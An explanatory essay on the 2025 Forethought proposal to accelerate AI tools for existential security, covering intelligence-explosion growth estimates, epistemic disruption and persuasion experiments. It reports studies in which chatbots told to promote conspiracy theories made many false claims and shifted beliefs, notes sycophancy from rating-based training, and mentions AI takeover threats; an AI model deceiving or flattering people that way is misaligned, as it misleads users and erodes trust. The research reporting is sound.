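# AI tools for existential security: the 2025 case for speeding up epistemic, coordination and risk-targeted applications

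## What did the 2025 papers propose?

AI tools for existential security are applications of artificial intelligence that could help humanity survive the rapid progress of AI. One example is a forecasting system that gives governments early warning of a new kind of weapon. Another is a system that checks whether two states are keeping an agreement without exposing either side's secrets. The phrase comes from a short paper by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (14 March 2025). They argued that people who work on preventing human extinction should speed up the development of these applications instead of waiting for them.

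The paper came out of Forethought, a small research nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Private individuals fund it, according to its *About us* page. The philosopher William MacAskill founded it with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They began work in mid-2024 and announced the group in a launch post, *Forethought*, on 11 March 2025. A much longer paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), came out the same day. In it, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse explained why they expected the coming years to be so demanding. Both men also commented on drafts of the paper about tools, so the two papers' agreement is only weak evidence for either.

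An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea has been in academic print since at least 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Existential Risks* that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to a critical phase. Toby Ord, another philosopher, counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes. He coined the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low", as quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*.

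Even a low existential risk adds up if it persists. If humanity faced a steady risk of one in a thousand each year, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. If the yearly risk started at the same level but halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%. So Ord's condition allows for some risk every year, provided that it keeps falling or is already extremely small. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt use the term "existential security" in their title, but most of their argument is about getting through the dangerous period just ahead, which is only the first part of security in Ord's sense.

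### A century in a decade

The longer paper gives the reasons for expecting a dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse were interested mainly in what comes after an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid growth in AI capability once AI does much of the research that improves AI. If AI can do the work of scientists in general, technology as a whole advances faster, including weapons.

They started from two growth rates as of early 2025. Human research effort was growing by about 4% a year, while they estimated that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year or more. By AI research effort they meant the research thinking done by all running AI systems, measured in equivalent human researchers. They got the 25-fold figure by multiplying two other estimates. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Performance that cost $20 per million tokens (the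 word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in late 2022 cost about 4 cents by early 2025. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each unit of computing power can run ten times as many models, and there is 2.5 times as much computing power, then 25 times as many models can run.

This difference in growth rates has little visible effect while AI contributes almost nothing to research, but the effect then appears very suddenly. Suppose AI research effort starts at a thousandth of human research effort and grows 25-fold a year. It matches human effort in a little over two years, and a year later the combined total is 13 times what it was when the two were equal.

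The calculation assumes that the trends will continue until AI matches human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought likely within two decades and possible well within one. It also assumes that 25 times as many AI researchers would contribute 25 times as much research, which they called reasonable while conceding that others might dispute it. On the other hand, the figure of 25 excludes any gain from the models becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

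More effort does not bring progress in proportion, so there is another step. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a simple growth model with two kinds of diminishing returns: the easy discoveries run out, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In this model, fitting a hundred years of technological progress at the recent rate into ten years takes a rise in total research effort of about 600-fold over the decade. They rounded that up to 1,000, then multiplied by ten again because research needs physical experiments as well as thinking. That makes 10,000. For comparison, they made a cautious projection for the decade after AI draws level, in which power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of improvements to its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in that projection, or about ten million-fold in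 all. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the low end at ten billion-fold, but the smaller figure is already a thousand times what they need.)

The weakest part of the argument is probably its tenfold allowance for experiments, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed rather than estimated. If clinical trials and pilot plants slow research by more than that, extra thinking might do little good, however much of it there is. They answered that the slowest field does not set the average pace. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly while drug trials remained slow, and laboratories could use enormous amounts of AI thinking to choose the right experiments. They judged a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not". The proposal about tools depends on a weaker claim, that AI is improving fast enough for a few months to make a difference.

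### People do not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse worried that human decision-making would fail to keep up with fast progress, though they did not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress. They illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in which everything the world discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 stand-off that brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, would have started in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have produced a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

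If people had also thought and talked ten times faster, only the dates would have changed. The problem is that technology speeds up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offered a second version, in which the century takes its full hundred years but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

The second version is the better guide. Taken literally, the 31-hour figure overstates the problem, since the pace of the real crisis depended on ships, cables and tired officials, and faster laboratories would not have shortened it much. But they could bring on more such crises in a year, over less familiar weapons, with less time to learn from one before the next. Institutions would lag as well. In 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days'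 notice of such meetings. If a century of change happened in a decade, a month's delay would be more like a ten-month delay at the ordinary pace.

Human judgement becomes the bottleneck just as the "grand challenges" arrive, MacAskill and Moorhouse's term for developments whose handling significantly changes how well the future goes. Among other preparations, they recommended building AI tools for reasoning and deal-making early, so that people already use them when the pace of change picks up. They gave this idea only a few paragraphs, but three days later Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed a full programme for building such tools.

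### Changing the order of arrival

The principle behind the programme, differential technological development, predates both papers. It means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, trace the concept to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The familiar example is climate policy, where governments have pushed low-emission technologies ahead of others. *Differential technology development* covers both technologies that reduce the risk from another technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, and technologies that replace it, as solar panels do. Relative timing matters in both cases. A method for making vaccines quickly is far more useful if it exists a year before somebody engineers a virus than a year after.

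In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt applied the principle to AI and divided the result along two lines. One can speed things up or slow them down. And one can do this to applications, the uses to which people put AI, or to paradigms, the basic ways of building it. An AI agent, for instance, might be a language model inside scaffolding (software around a trained model, such as prompts, tools and workflows), which leaves a good deal of its working open to view. Or it might be a single system that developers train from end to end on its task, whose working is harder to follow. That is a difference of paradigm. Crossing the two lines gives four combinations:

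| | Applications | Paradigms |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | Building tools for forecasting or treaty verification sooner | Helping a safer way of building AI to catch on, for example agents with readable scaffolding |
| Slowing down | Discouraging investors and developers from a dangerous use | Taxing or regulating a less safe way of building AI |

The 2025 proposal, called differential application development, occupies the top left quarter. The papers also supported slowing down risky developments as part of the effort, but described this as less cooperative and harder to do. They were more ambivalent about paradigms. People build on whatever foundations they find, so a successful push for a safer paradigm could have lasting effects. But which paradigm wins may be partly inevitable, competing against rich companies is expensive, and work on a paradigm may speed up AI in general more than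 work on a single application would. The line between applications and paradigms is also blurry, because an application sometimes becomes the foundation for the next generation.

The choice of focus reflects what the authors knew about as well as their judgement of where the best opportunities lie. In a podcast conversation with Moorhouse, Vaintrob said that paradigms were a little outside her area. The appendices suggest that faster development of safer paradigms may deserve more attention than it gets.

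The proposal closely resembles defensive accelerationism, which calls for building protective technology of every kind, from vaccines to missile defence. The investor Matt Clifford promotes this programme in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024), and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, ties it to spreading power widely in *d/acc* (2025). Unlike defensive accelerationism, the proposal concerns only AI and targets existential risk rather than defence in general.

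### The argument in four premises

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had three kinds of application in mind:

- Epistemic tools help people find out what is true, what is likely and what matters.
- Coordination tools help parties reach, check and keep agreements.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with one particular danger, such as misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests), stolen models or engineered pandemics.

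Their case for speeding these up comes down to four premises.

1. The tools would help. People who see a danger coming, can agree on a response and have the means to carry it out are more likely to survive it.
2. People can change when the tools arrive. Markets will produce most valuable applications before long, but markets have gaps and take time, so deliberate effort could bring some tools forward by weeks and others by many months or even years.
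3. Small changes in timing matter. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can decide whether a protective capability comes before or after the danger it answers.
4. Few people are working on this, relative to how important it is.

The first three premises work like factors in a multiplication, so if any of them is close to zero, the benefit is too. For example, a charity's work on an excellent negotiation tool adds nothing if a company would have released the same tool that month anyway. The first premise requires both that a tool works and that the right people use it. Vaintrob seems to have been less sure about adoption. In her conversation with Moorhouse, she raised it as a worry about epistemic tools and said she was quite worried about it for coordination tools as well.

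Unlike the first three, the fourth premise concerns whether one more person would achieve more here than elsewhere, which matters because the paper is largely advice to people who already work on existential risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that work on these tools offers a chance to steer much more thinking than direct technical research does, and that AI will eventually do most of that thinking. They also thought it lets many people work in parallel, whereas in politics they would compete for a few positions of power.

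The conclusion also rests on an assumption missing from the list, that developing the tools sooner does not do more harm than good. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt addressed this separately, in a warning about the misuse of coordination tools and in an appendix on whether such work would speed up AI progress in general.

The 2025 papers proposed a large shift of effort. They suggested that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should make these applications a focus immediately, and that the share could reasonably pass half by the time the applications had become a big deal. Both numbers are uncalculated guesses, based partly on how quickly AI seemed to be improving. At the time of writing, in February 2025, the authors suspected that a lot of work was "on the cusp of automation".

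## Why is epistemic disruption called a grand challenge?

MacAskill and Moorhouse listed "epistemic disruption" among the grand challenges of an intelligence explosion, alongside AI takeover and new weapons of mass destruction. The term refers to the large effect, good and bad, of advanced AI on how people and societies reason and form beliefs. They did not count on AI leaving people's judgement unchanged or improving it without help, either of which would leave little reason to speed up epistemic tools.

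### What makes a challenge grand

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the exact definition of a grand challenge in a footnote, using two imaginary futures. In the bad one, humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. In the good one, everyone is perfectly moral and works together to produce the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about handling it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between these two futures. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. For a civilisation otherwise headed for the good future, a decision that changed the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would just qualify.

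The definition of a grand challenge covers more than existential risk. It includes lasting but partial losses, such as a technology that might let a totalitarian regime seize 1% of all resources forever. It also includes a stable world dictatorship under which a successful revolution might remain possible but very unlikely. Humanity would technically keep its potential, but most of the future's expected value would be lost. Someone who values only the next few decades can apply the same definition to that period.

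A thousandth is a low bar, so a development can clear it and still be likely to turn out well. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought epistemic disruption would probably turn out well, and they did not calculate whether it clears the bar. They argued that the quality of people's reasoning affects how they handle most of the other challenges, including concentrated power, the lock-in of particular values, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of space. A government that cannot tell good advice from bad, for example, is more likely to mishandle a new weapon. Even a slight decline or improvement in judgement could therefore raise or lower many large risks at once. They also thought this challenge might arrive before AI could help to govern it.

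### Four ways for judgement to fail

The most familiar worry is super-persuasion. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a rough estimate that the world spends ten billion dollars a year on propaganda. It spends hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where advertisers quickly learn what works. Once AI can write fluent, targeted arguments for false claims, anyone, whether a government or its opponents, could buy the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers.

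Sensible people might also start to ignore arguments altogether, because if AI can argue for any view better than any human can, a good argument is no longer much reason to believe its conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this stubbornness against persuasion. The pace of change would make it worse, since decision-makers would get conflicting advice from several AI systems and have little time to work out which to trust.

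Super-persuasion leads people to believe too much. The obvious defence is to become suspicious of everything, but that leads to stubbornness, where people believe too little. Suppose somebody accepts 80% of the true claims they meet and 40% of the false ones. If suspicion halves both rates, they believe half as many false claims, but they now reject 60% of the true ones instead of 20%. They need to get better at telling the two apart, which a general warning about AI does not teach. People can become stubborn even if AI is not very persuasive, because they only have to fear that it is.

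A third danger is viral ideologies, bundles of ideas that spread widely although they are false or harmful. The false belief that Jews murdered Christians for their blood lasted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Some ideologies protect themselves by teaching believers to dismiss or reinterpret any evidence against them. In the past, people with badly wrong beliefs tended to suffer for them, which somewhat limited such ideologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this limit could weaken as survival comes to depend less on what people believe, and that AI could search deliberately for ideas that spread well.

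Lastly, society might ignore important new truths. AI could make discoveries as unsettling as heliocentrism or evolution, some of which should change people's plans. Institutions might be too slow to respond, or have an interest in keeping the old methods. Stubbornness makes this more likely, because people who have learned to discount persuasive arguments from AI will also discount correct ones.

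Only super-persuasion has received much experimental testing. The arguments about viral ideologies and neglected truths rest on historical comparisons, which show that such things happen but not that AI would make them more common.

### How persuasive is AI?

The evidence that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited on super-persuasion was fairly reassuring. In the spring of 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues. They ran an experiment on 25,982 US adults, some of whom read one of these messages or one by a human before giving their opinion, while a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. For a model with N billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, a measure of its size),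 the fitted effect in percentage points was roughly

5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling in size therefore adds the same 0.9 points, whether the model grows from one billion parameters to two or from 500 billion to a trillion. The second step costs vastly more. Larger models also seemed to owe their advantage to writing coherently and staying on topic, which the leading models already did perfectly. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that a ceiling was close. None of the models beat the human-written messages by a statistically significant margin.

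But the ceiling applied to single messages, and chatbots hold conversations. The following year several of the same researchers, now working with the UK AI Security Institute, ran a much larger study, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then varied almost everything that people had suspected of making AI persuasive:

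| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
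| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Model size helped, but less than post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. With the reply-picking method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. If persuasiveness had depended mainly on size, a few companies could have controlled the most persuasive systems. Targeting messages to individuals, which people had feared, added very little to persuasiveness.

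Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Most were accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When told to rely on facts and evidence, GPT-4.5 made accurate claims 56% of the time, compared with 70% under other instructions. The errors seem to result from making as many claims as possible. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but did not become more persuasive.

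An AI with every advantage combined would move opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Roughly two fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Later models were more persuasive than professional political advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In the first, four chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Part of the difference may come from the extra attention people gave the chatbots, since the video lasted no more than a minute and the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over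 seven turns.

The two teams disagree about why AI persuades. Chen and colleagues tested the British study's instruction to rely on information and found that it made some models more persuasive and others less, cutting GPT-5's effect almost in half. In their conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion, but urging people to take some action was strongly linked with it. That second result is only a correlation, since a chatbot may urge action in response to signs that the person is already being persuaded.

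Views about candidates may be harder to change than views about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

These findings fall well short of showing that AI can persuade people of even the wildest falsehoods, but they do show more persuasive power than the 2024 result suggested, because the supposed ceiling held only for one kind of text. The largest unknown is whether people will have such conversations outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee for as few as two turns, and most continued for longer, which suggests some willingness. But people at home can stop at any time, and those with no interest in politics may never start.

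### Does the truth have an advantage?

How persuasive AI is matters less than whether it moves people further towards truth than towards falsehood. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best evidence for optimism was a 2024 experiment, also in *Science*, in which short dialogues with GPT-4 cut people's confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect lasted at least a couple of months.

Later experiments have mostly supported this result. Researchers who varied the AI's instructions found that it persuaded people through facts and evidence, and the dialogues still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A conspiracy theory only a few days old is a harder test because there are few facts to cite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran this test within days of the attempt to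 assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 compared with people who had talked to the AI about something else. A plain list of the known facts reduced belief much less. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was public about the gunman, the AI argued less from evidence and more often urged people to wait for it.

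Costello and colleagues found mixed longer-term results. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had received the debunking had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the dialogue made no measurable difference to beliefs about a later church shooting, but it slightly lowered belief in conspiracies in general.

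None of these experiments gave falsehood the same chance. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did so in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for it or against it. Except where the researchers told it to be truthful, the AI had permission to lie. They found these average changes in belief, again out of 100:

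| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

On average, then, the truth had no reliable advantage. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at misleading people, while leaving it almost as effective at correcting them. This was partly because the model sometimes started assembling true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it kept arguing for the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which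 checking each claim separately would not have caught.

The table omits GPT-5.2 because, when told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a powerful model can resist this kind of misuse, but the other three leading models in the experiment did not.

Two more findings suggest that truth has an advantage. Dialogues against a conspiracy theory were more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the AI argued for the theory. The misleading AI changed what people believed but had little effect on what they said they would post online, whereas the honest one greatly reduced their willingness to share conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues also found that after a second conversation, in which the misleading AI corrected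 its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

The correction came immediately, though, and from a source that admitted its deception, which a real propagandist would not do. The participants were also unsure to begin with, which made them easier to sway than firm believers or sceptics. Those who trusted AI more changed their views further both when deceived and when corrected, and blanket suspicion would make people harder to correct as well as harder to deceive.

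### Will users choose honest models?

Despite the four dangers, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably improve reasoning overall. They expected gains from AI fact-checking, forecasting and advice. They also expected competition to help. They explicitly assumed that users would prefer honest, truthful and reliable models, and expected developers in an open market to supply them.

The market works this way only if users can recognise an honest model and prefer it to the alternatives. The conspiracy experiments cast doubt on both conditions. In the first experiment, more than a quarter of the misleading AI's claims were false. Yet participants rated its arguments higher than the honest AI's (4.1 out of 5 against 3.8), said it told them more that they did not know, and found it more collaborative. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds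 of conversation, but more after the misleading kind.

Costello and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI agreed with them and the honest one contradicted them. If so, users were rewarding agreement rather than falsehood. The market would also reward agreement, which would lead to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings could unintentionally make it more agreeable and less truthful.

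Some of the evidence points the other way. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people rated the honest AI slightly higher, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. They also gave their ratings after one conversation, so the ratings may not predict which AI people would choose in a market. Over months of use, people may notice that a model misleads them, and journalists and independent testers can discover it too.

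AI models show no clear sign of being steadily selected for honesty. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell by 12.5 percentage points in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. The model was told to persuade in those tests, so the results may not reflect its everyday answers. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, was the one that refused to promote conspiracy theories. Developers can evidently build models that are hard to use for spreading falsehoods, but in early 2026 they could also sell models that weren't.

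The market argument also leaves out customers who buy AI to run propaganda campaigns. They want it to persuade other people, who have no say in the purchase. Even if every ordinary user insisted on an honest assistant, a campaign could still use a small open model tuned for persuasion. Honest assistants might help people resist, if people consulted them about what they had heard.

Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that future AI advisers could either confirm a user's worldview or push the user to question it. They recommended early work on model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Such work seems a safer basis for optimism than user preference.

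### Exaggerated fears, or collapse?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much harder to fool than this implies. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that people who focus on misinformation misunderstand why others believe and act on bad information. In his view, even intelligent and vigilant people hold bad beliefs because they deceive themselves and side with their group. If demand limits how many people hold such beliefs, an AI that makes falsehoods easier to produce changes little.

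MacAskill and Moorhouse cite both men, but to support the claim that stubbornness is dangerous. If people are already slow to change their minds when they cannot answer an argument, they may also be slow to accept good advice from AI. This vigilance protects people from propaganda, but it also leads them to reject unwelcome truths.

The experiments count against a strong version of the sceptics' view, that people reliably respond to good arguments over bad ones. If that were true, an AI arguing for the truth should have been more persuasive than one that lied, and on average it was not. But the experiments don't refute the sceptics' broader point that mass persuasion usually fails. The experimenters arranged for people to pay attention, on topics where they were undecided or open to argument, with nobody arguing the other side. Real propaganda competes for attention with everything else,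 including rival propaganda, and its audience can ask friends or look things up.

At the other extreme, the essay *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* puts the chance that humanity's ways of deciding what is true will break down during an intelligence explosion at 70%. Its main argument is that the remedies depend on a stability that an intelligence explosion would destroy. Fact-checking works among people who broadly agree on what counts as evidence, and a forecasting system earns trust through a track record, which people would not have time to build. The essay also describes new sources of confusion, such as convincing simulations of dead relatives, and a class of people who refuse to enhance their minds and can no longer follow public debate.

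The author has since called much of the essay's language "overly dramatic and not carefully reasoned enough" and now has only 30% confidence in its specific claims, but still estimates a 70% chance of some form of collapse.

A reader's reply beneath the essay argues that even upsetting discoveries might leave most beliefs unchanged. People can argue about the nature of causality, or even of logic, and still think sensibly about everyday politics. They are freest to hold absurd views when mistakes have no consequences for them, as with the age of the Earth, but are usually right about which side of the road to drive on. They also already rely on experts for most of what they know, and can stop listening to a source that reasons poorly. The reply is persuasive about private life but weaker about rare public decisions, such as how to respond to a new weapon, where a voter's mistake has almost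 no consequences for that voter and a government may not get a second try. The reader conceded that the prospect of an excluded class was worrying.

By March 2026 the essay's author had become more hopeful, after Forethought published a series of designs for AI tools to improve collective reasoning. The author thought society would probably avoid collapse if it managed to put these designs into practice ("a big if").

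## Why not leave the work to later, more capable AI?

Someone could accept that all these dangers are real and still put off working on them, because later AI may handle them far better than people can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that the future is all or nothing and depends only on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. On this view, early work on anything else is wasted. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and no earlier treaty or forecasting system will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to counter propaganda, draft treaties and defend against new weapons, and it will do all of that better than they could have.

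The rapid growth behind the 2025 proposal strengthens the case for waiting. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it doubles about every 2.6 months, and AI would do as much research in the next 2.6 months as in its entire history. A team might spend two years building a negotiation tool, only for a new model to build a better one in an afternoon.

The view makes an exception for alignment, so it gives no reason to postpone AI tools for alignment research. It is an objection to working now on the rest of the programme, which covers epistemic tools, coordination tools and defences against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

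MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some projects should wait. But they argue that many important decisions will come before superintelligence, and that once it exists, its help may arrive late, reach the wrong people or take a bad form.

### Decisions that will not wait

Human attempts to seize power are probably the clearest case. AI can more easily help people who already have some power than take over by itself, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human takeover to come before the danger of an AI takeover. A faction in a government or an AI company might use AI well short of superintelligence to entrench itself. Nobody else could later use a superintelligence to restore the balance, because the faction would control it. The all-or-nothing view overlooks the possibility that AI does exactly what its owners want and they use it to seize power.

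Epistemic disruption has not waited either. The persuasion experiments of 2024 to 2026 used models that were already on the market.

The chance to prevent a later problem sometimes comes early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. Politicians and chief executives also tend to stay in their posts for years, so those who decide how to use superintelligence may take office before it arrives.

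Other bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think they have some chance of controlling superintelligence first. A country with a 20% chance of gaining all the world's power and resources would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, so both sides could gain by agreeing in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse say such a deal is possible "in principle at least". In practice, something would have to hold the winner to its promise.

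These are good reasons to prepare early, but not all of them are reasons to build AI tools. Getting responsible people into office depends more on elections and appointments than on software. The bargain between rivals, though, could depend on a tool for checking or enforcing agreements, which would have to work before one side pulled clearly ahead.

Early work can also put off decisions until later AI can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people can use superintelligence to work out how to govern space before anyone claims it. Much of the argument for waiting still holds under this proposal, but somebody has to negotiate the agreement first.

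### Who gets help, and what kind

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that work done today can change when superintelligence arrives, who gets its help and what character it has. They are replying to the all-or-nothing view, which assumes that superintelligence will arrive on a fixed date and help everyone.

People can make AI useful for a particular task sooner by preparing inputs such as good data and well-defined questions, and by removing obstacles to its use. In early 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the United States or Britain could not easily use the most powerful models. Procurement rules and privacy worries could keep AI advice out of government when it is most needed.

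Officials with access to AI advice may still ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials can already consult impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. Trust in an AI adviser would take time to build, and more computing power would not eliminate all of the delay. For example, a system that forecasts events a year ahead needs at least a year to show that its live forecasts are accurate.

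Access to superintelligent advice might go to a few company leaders, to influential people in one country, or to everyone through openly published models. If only a small group has access, the rest of society may be unable to hold that group to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

Character matters because, of two equally capable advisers, one might help a politician pursue narrow self-interest while the other might refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider an AI that is told to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be before it refuses? Leaving this question to superintelligence would be circular, because its answer would depend on the character its developers had already given it.

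The replies about access and trust most directly support building tools early. A new model may make the old software worthless, but a ministry that has spent two years learning to use AI forecasts can put the new model to work immediately.

### Work that should wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse give drug discovery as an example of work to put off. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, money spent now on searching by hand helps only until then, after which the AI's results will far exceed the earlier ones. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, since both will probably come late in an intelligence explosion. They would still like at least a few people to develop expertise in these areas, in case these technologies affect other challenges.

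Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply the same reasoning to their own field. They expect some current work on existential risk to become obsolete soon, and advise people to put off a task if AI will be able to do it easily later. But they also think using AI slightly too early is useful, because it teaches people how to automate their work.

Early work therefore makes sense if people need the result before better AI arrives, or if some of the benefit lasts after newer models replace current ones. A hand-built, general-purpose negotiation program might meet neither condition. A program for one urgent set of talks could meet the first, and a collection of past negotiations for training future models could meet the second.

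### What a few months are worth

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put no numbers on their premise that small changes in timing matter, but two simple calculations illustrate it.

At a growth rate of 25-fold a year, AI research effort grows by a factor of 25^(3/12), or about 2.2, over three months and 25^(6/12), or 5, over six months. A team that is always six months behind in using AI therefore has only a fifth of the research effort it would have at the frontier, if nothing else differs. It would still get more than a fifth of the results, because research has diminishing returns.

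In the second illustration, a remedy is equally likely to arrive at any time from 12 months before the danger it addresses to 12 months after. Bringing the remedy forward by three months changes which comes first only if the remedy would otherwise have arrived less than three months after the danger. The chance of that is 3 in 24, or 12.5%.

Even when the remedy still comes second, the world spends less time exposed to the danger. Averaged over all cases, including those with no exposure, the exposed period falls from 3 months to about 1.7:

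| Speed-up | Growth in AI research effort over that time | Cases in which the order reverses | Average exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.0 months |
| One month | 1.3-fold | 4% | 2.5 months |
| Three months | 2.2-fold | 12.5% | 1.7 months |
| Six months | 5-fold | 25% | 0.8 months |

If the chance of disaster is the same in every exposed month, a three-month speed-up removes about 44% of the risk, far more than you would expect from the 12.5% figure.

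These results depend heavily on the assumed spread. If the gap between the risk and its remedy could be anything up to three years in either direction, a three-month speed-up would change which comes first in only about 4% of cases. If the remedy is certain to be at least six months late, the same speed-up would never change the order, but it would still shorten the exposure.

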